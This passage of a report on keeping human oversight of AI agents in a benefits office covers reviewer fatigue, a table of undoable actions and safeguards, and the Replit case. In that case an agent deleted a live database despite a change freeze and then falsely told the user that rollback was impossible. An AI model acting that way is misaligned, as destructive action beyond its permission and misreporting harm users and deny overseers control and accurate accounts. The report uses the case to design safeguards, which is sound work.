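| Behavioural monitoring | The office checks whether reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant |
| Training and exercises | Caseworkers decide some claims unaided and learn to notice when their attention drops |
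| Workload and scheduling | Caseworkers take breaks and swap oversight for other work |
| Role design | The person who approves an action doesn't benefit from its approval |

The office could also monitor the agent, for example by asking it to summarise a deliberately deleted file and checking whether it reports that the file is missing or invents a summary. Auditors could also compare the agent's account of its work with the log of what it did. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring staff is a form of surveillance, and that managers may use the data to judge performance. They also suggest tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and whether the agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as reviewers tire, but both ideas are new and untested.

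One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up, and that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan already running. This difference is real, but it shows only that adapting will be harder. Long-term studies of people who work with agents would be better evidence than the self-reports Mitchell and colleagues cite.

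Others think better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these are necessary, but point out that a tired reader won't use them well and that no screen design removes an excessive workload. The mixed results for explanations described earlier support Mitchell and colleagues' view.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that agents will become reliable enough to need no oversight. They argue that nobody has demonstrated such reliability yet and that current rules require oversight anyway. They also doubt that training agents on users' preferences will make them reliable enough, because users often prefer fluent, agreeable answers that discourage checking.

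Their proposals conflict less with Anthropic's approach than they might seem to, because both would have software check whatever needs no human judgement so that people can save their attention for the rest. The harder problem for an office is deciding which steps need human judgement, and the best guide is whether the office could undo them.

### Actions that can and cannot be undone

| What the agent does | Can the office undo it? | Safeguard |
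|---|---|---|
| Drafts a letter | Yes | A person reads the draft before sending it |
| Changes an income record | Yes, if the old figure survives and nobody has acted on the new one | The change waits in a separate copy until a person applies it |
| Deletes a claimant's folder | Only from a backup | A backup that the agent cannot alter, and approval first |
| Makes a payment | Sometimes, but recovering money can cause hardship | Approval first |
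| Emails personal data to the wrong person | No | Approval first |

The entries in the middle column can change with time. The office can replace a wrong income figure with the old one within minutes, but by the next morning the council tax team may have received the wrong one. If the new figure is first saved in a separate copy, it reaches no one else until the caseworker has compared it with the old one. Saving letters as drafts likewise lets the caseworker check them before they are sent.

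If only four of the agent's 100 hourly requests concern steps that the office cannot undo, the reviewer can spend five minutes on each and have 40 minutes left for other work. The other 96 can go ahead without her, as long as the office can reverse them and someone checks a sample. Even small changes can take a long time to reverse when there are many of them. An agent can make 2,000 overnight, and if each takes five minutes to correct by hand, correcting them all would take about 167 hours.

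The means of recovery should not depend on the agent, as Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, learned in July 2025. He was testing an agent from Replit, whose tools build software from instructions in ordinary language. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and told it not to proceed without human approval.

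When Lemkin tried to recover the data, the agent replied that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. This was wrong. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, he reported that the rollback had worked. These details come mainly from Lemkin, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. Fortune reports that Masad announced an automatic separation between test and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

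Lemkin's freeze was an instruction, which a language model may fail to follow. Replit's separation of the databases is a stronger safeguard because it is meant to keep an agent working on a test version away from live data. A benefits office should likewise give its agent an account without permission to delete folders or reach the backups.

Staff should also not rely on the agent's account of what it has done or whether they can reverse it. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged its answer. A caseworker should stop the agent and phone whoever runs the backups, who can check what they contain.

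The person responsible for undoing an agent's changes needs to have practised doing so. Restoring last night's backup would recover a deleted folder, but restoring the whole system from it would also erase everything caseworkers had correctly entered since. If the office's log records the old and new values for each change the agent makes, staff can reverse those changes and keep their own work.
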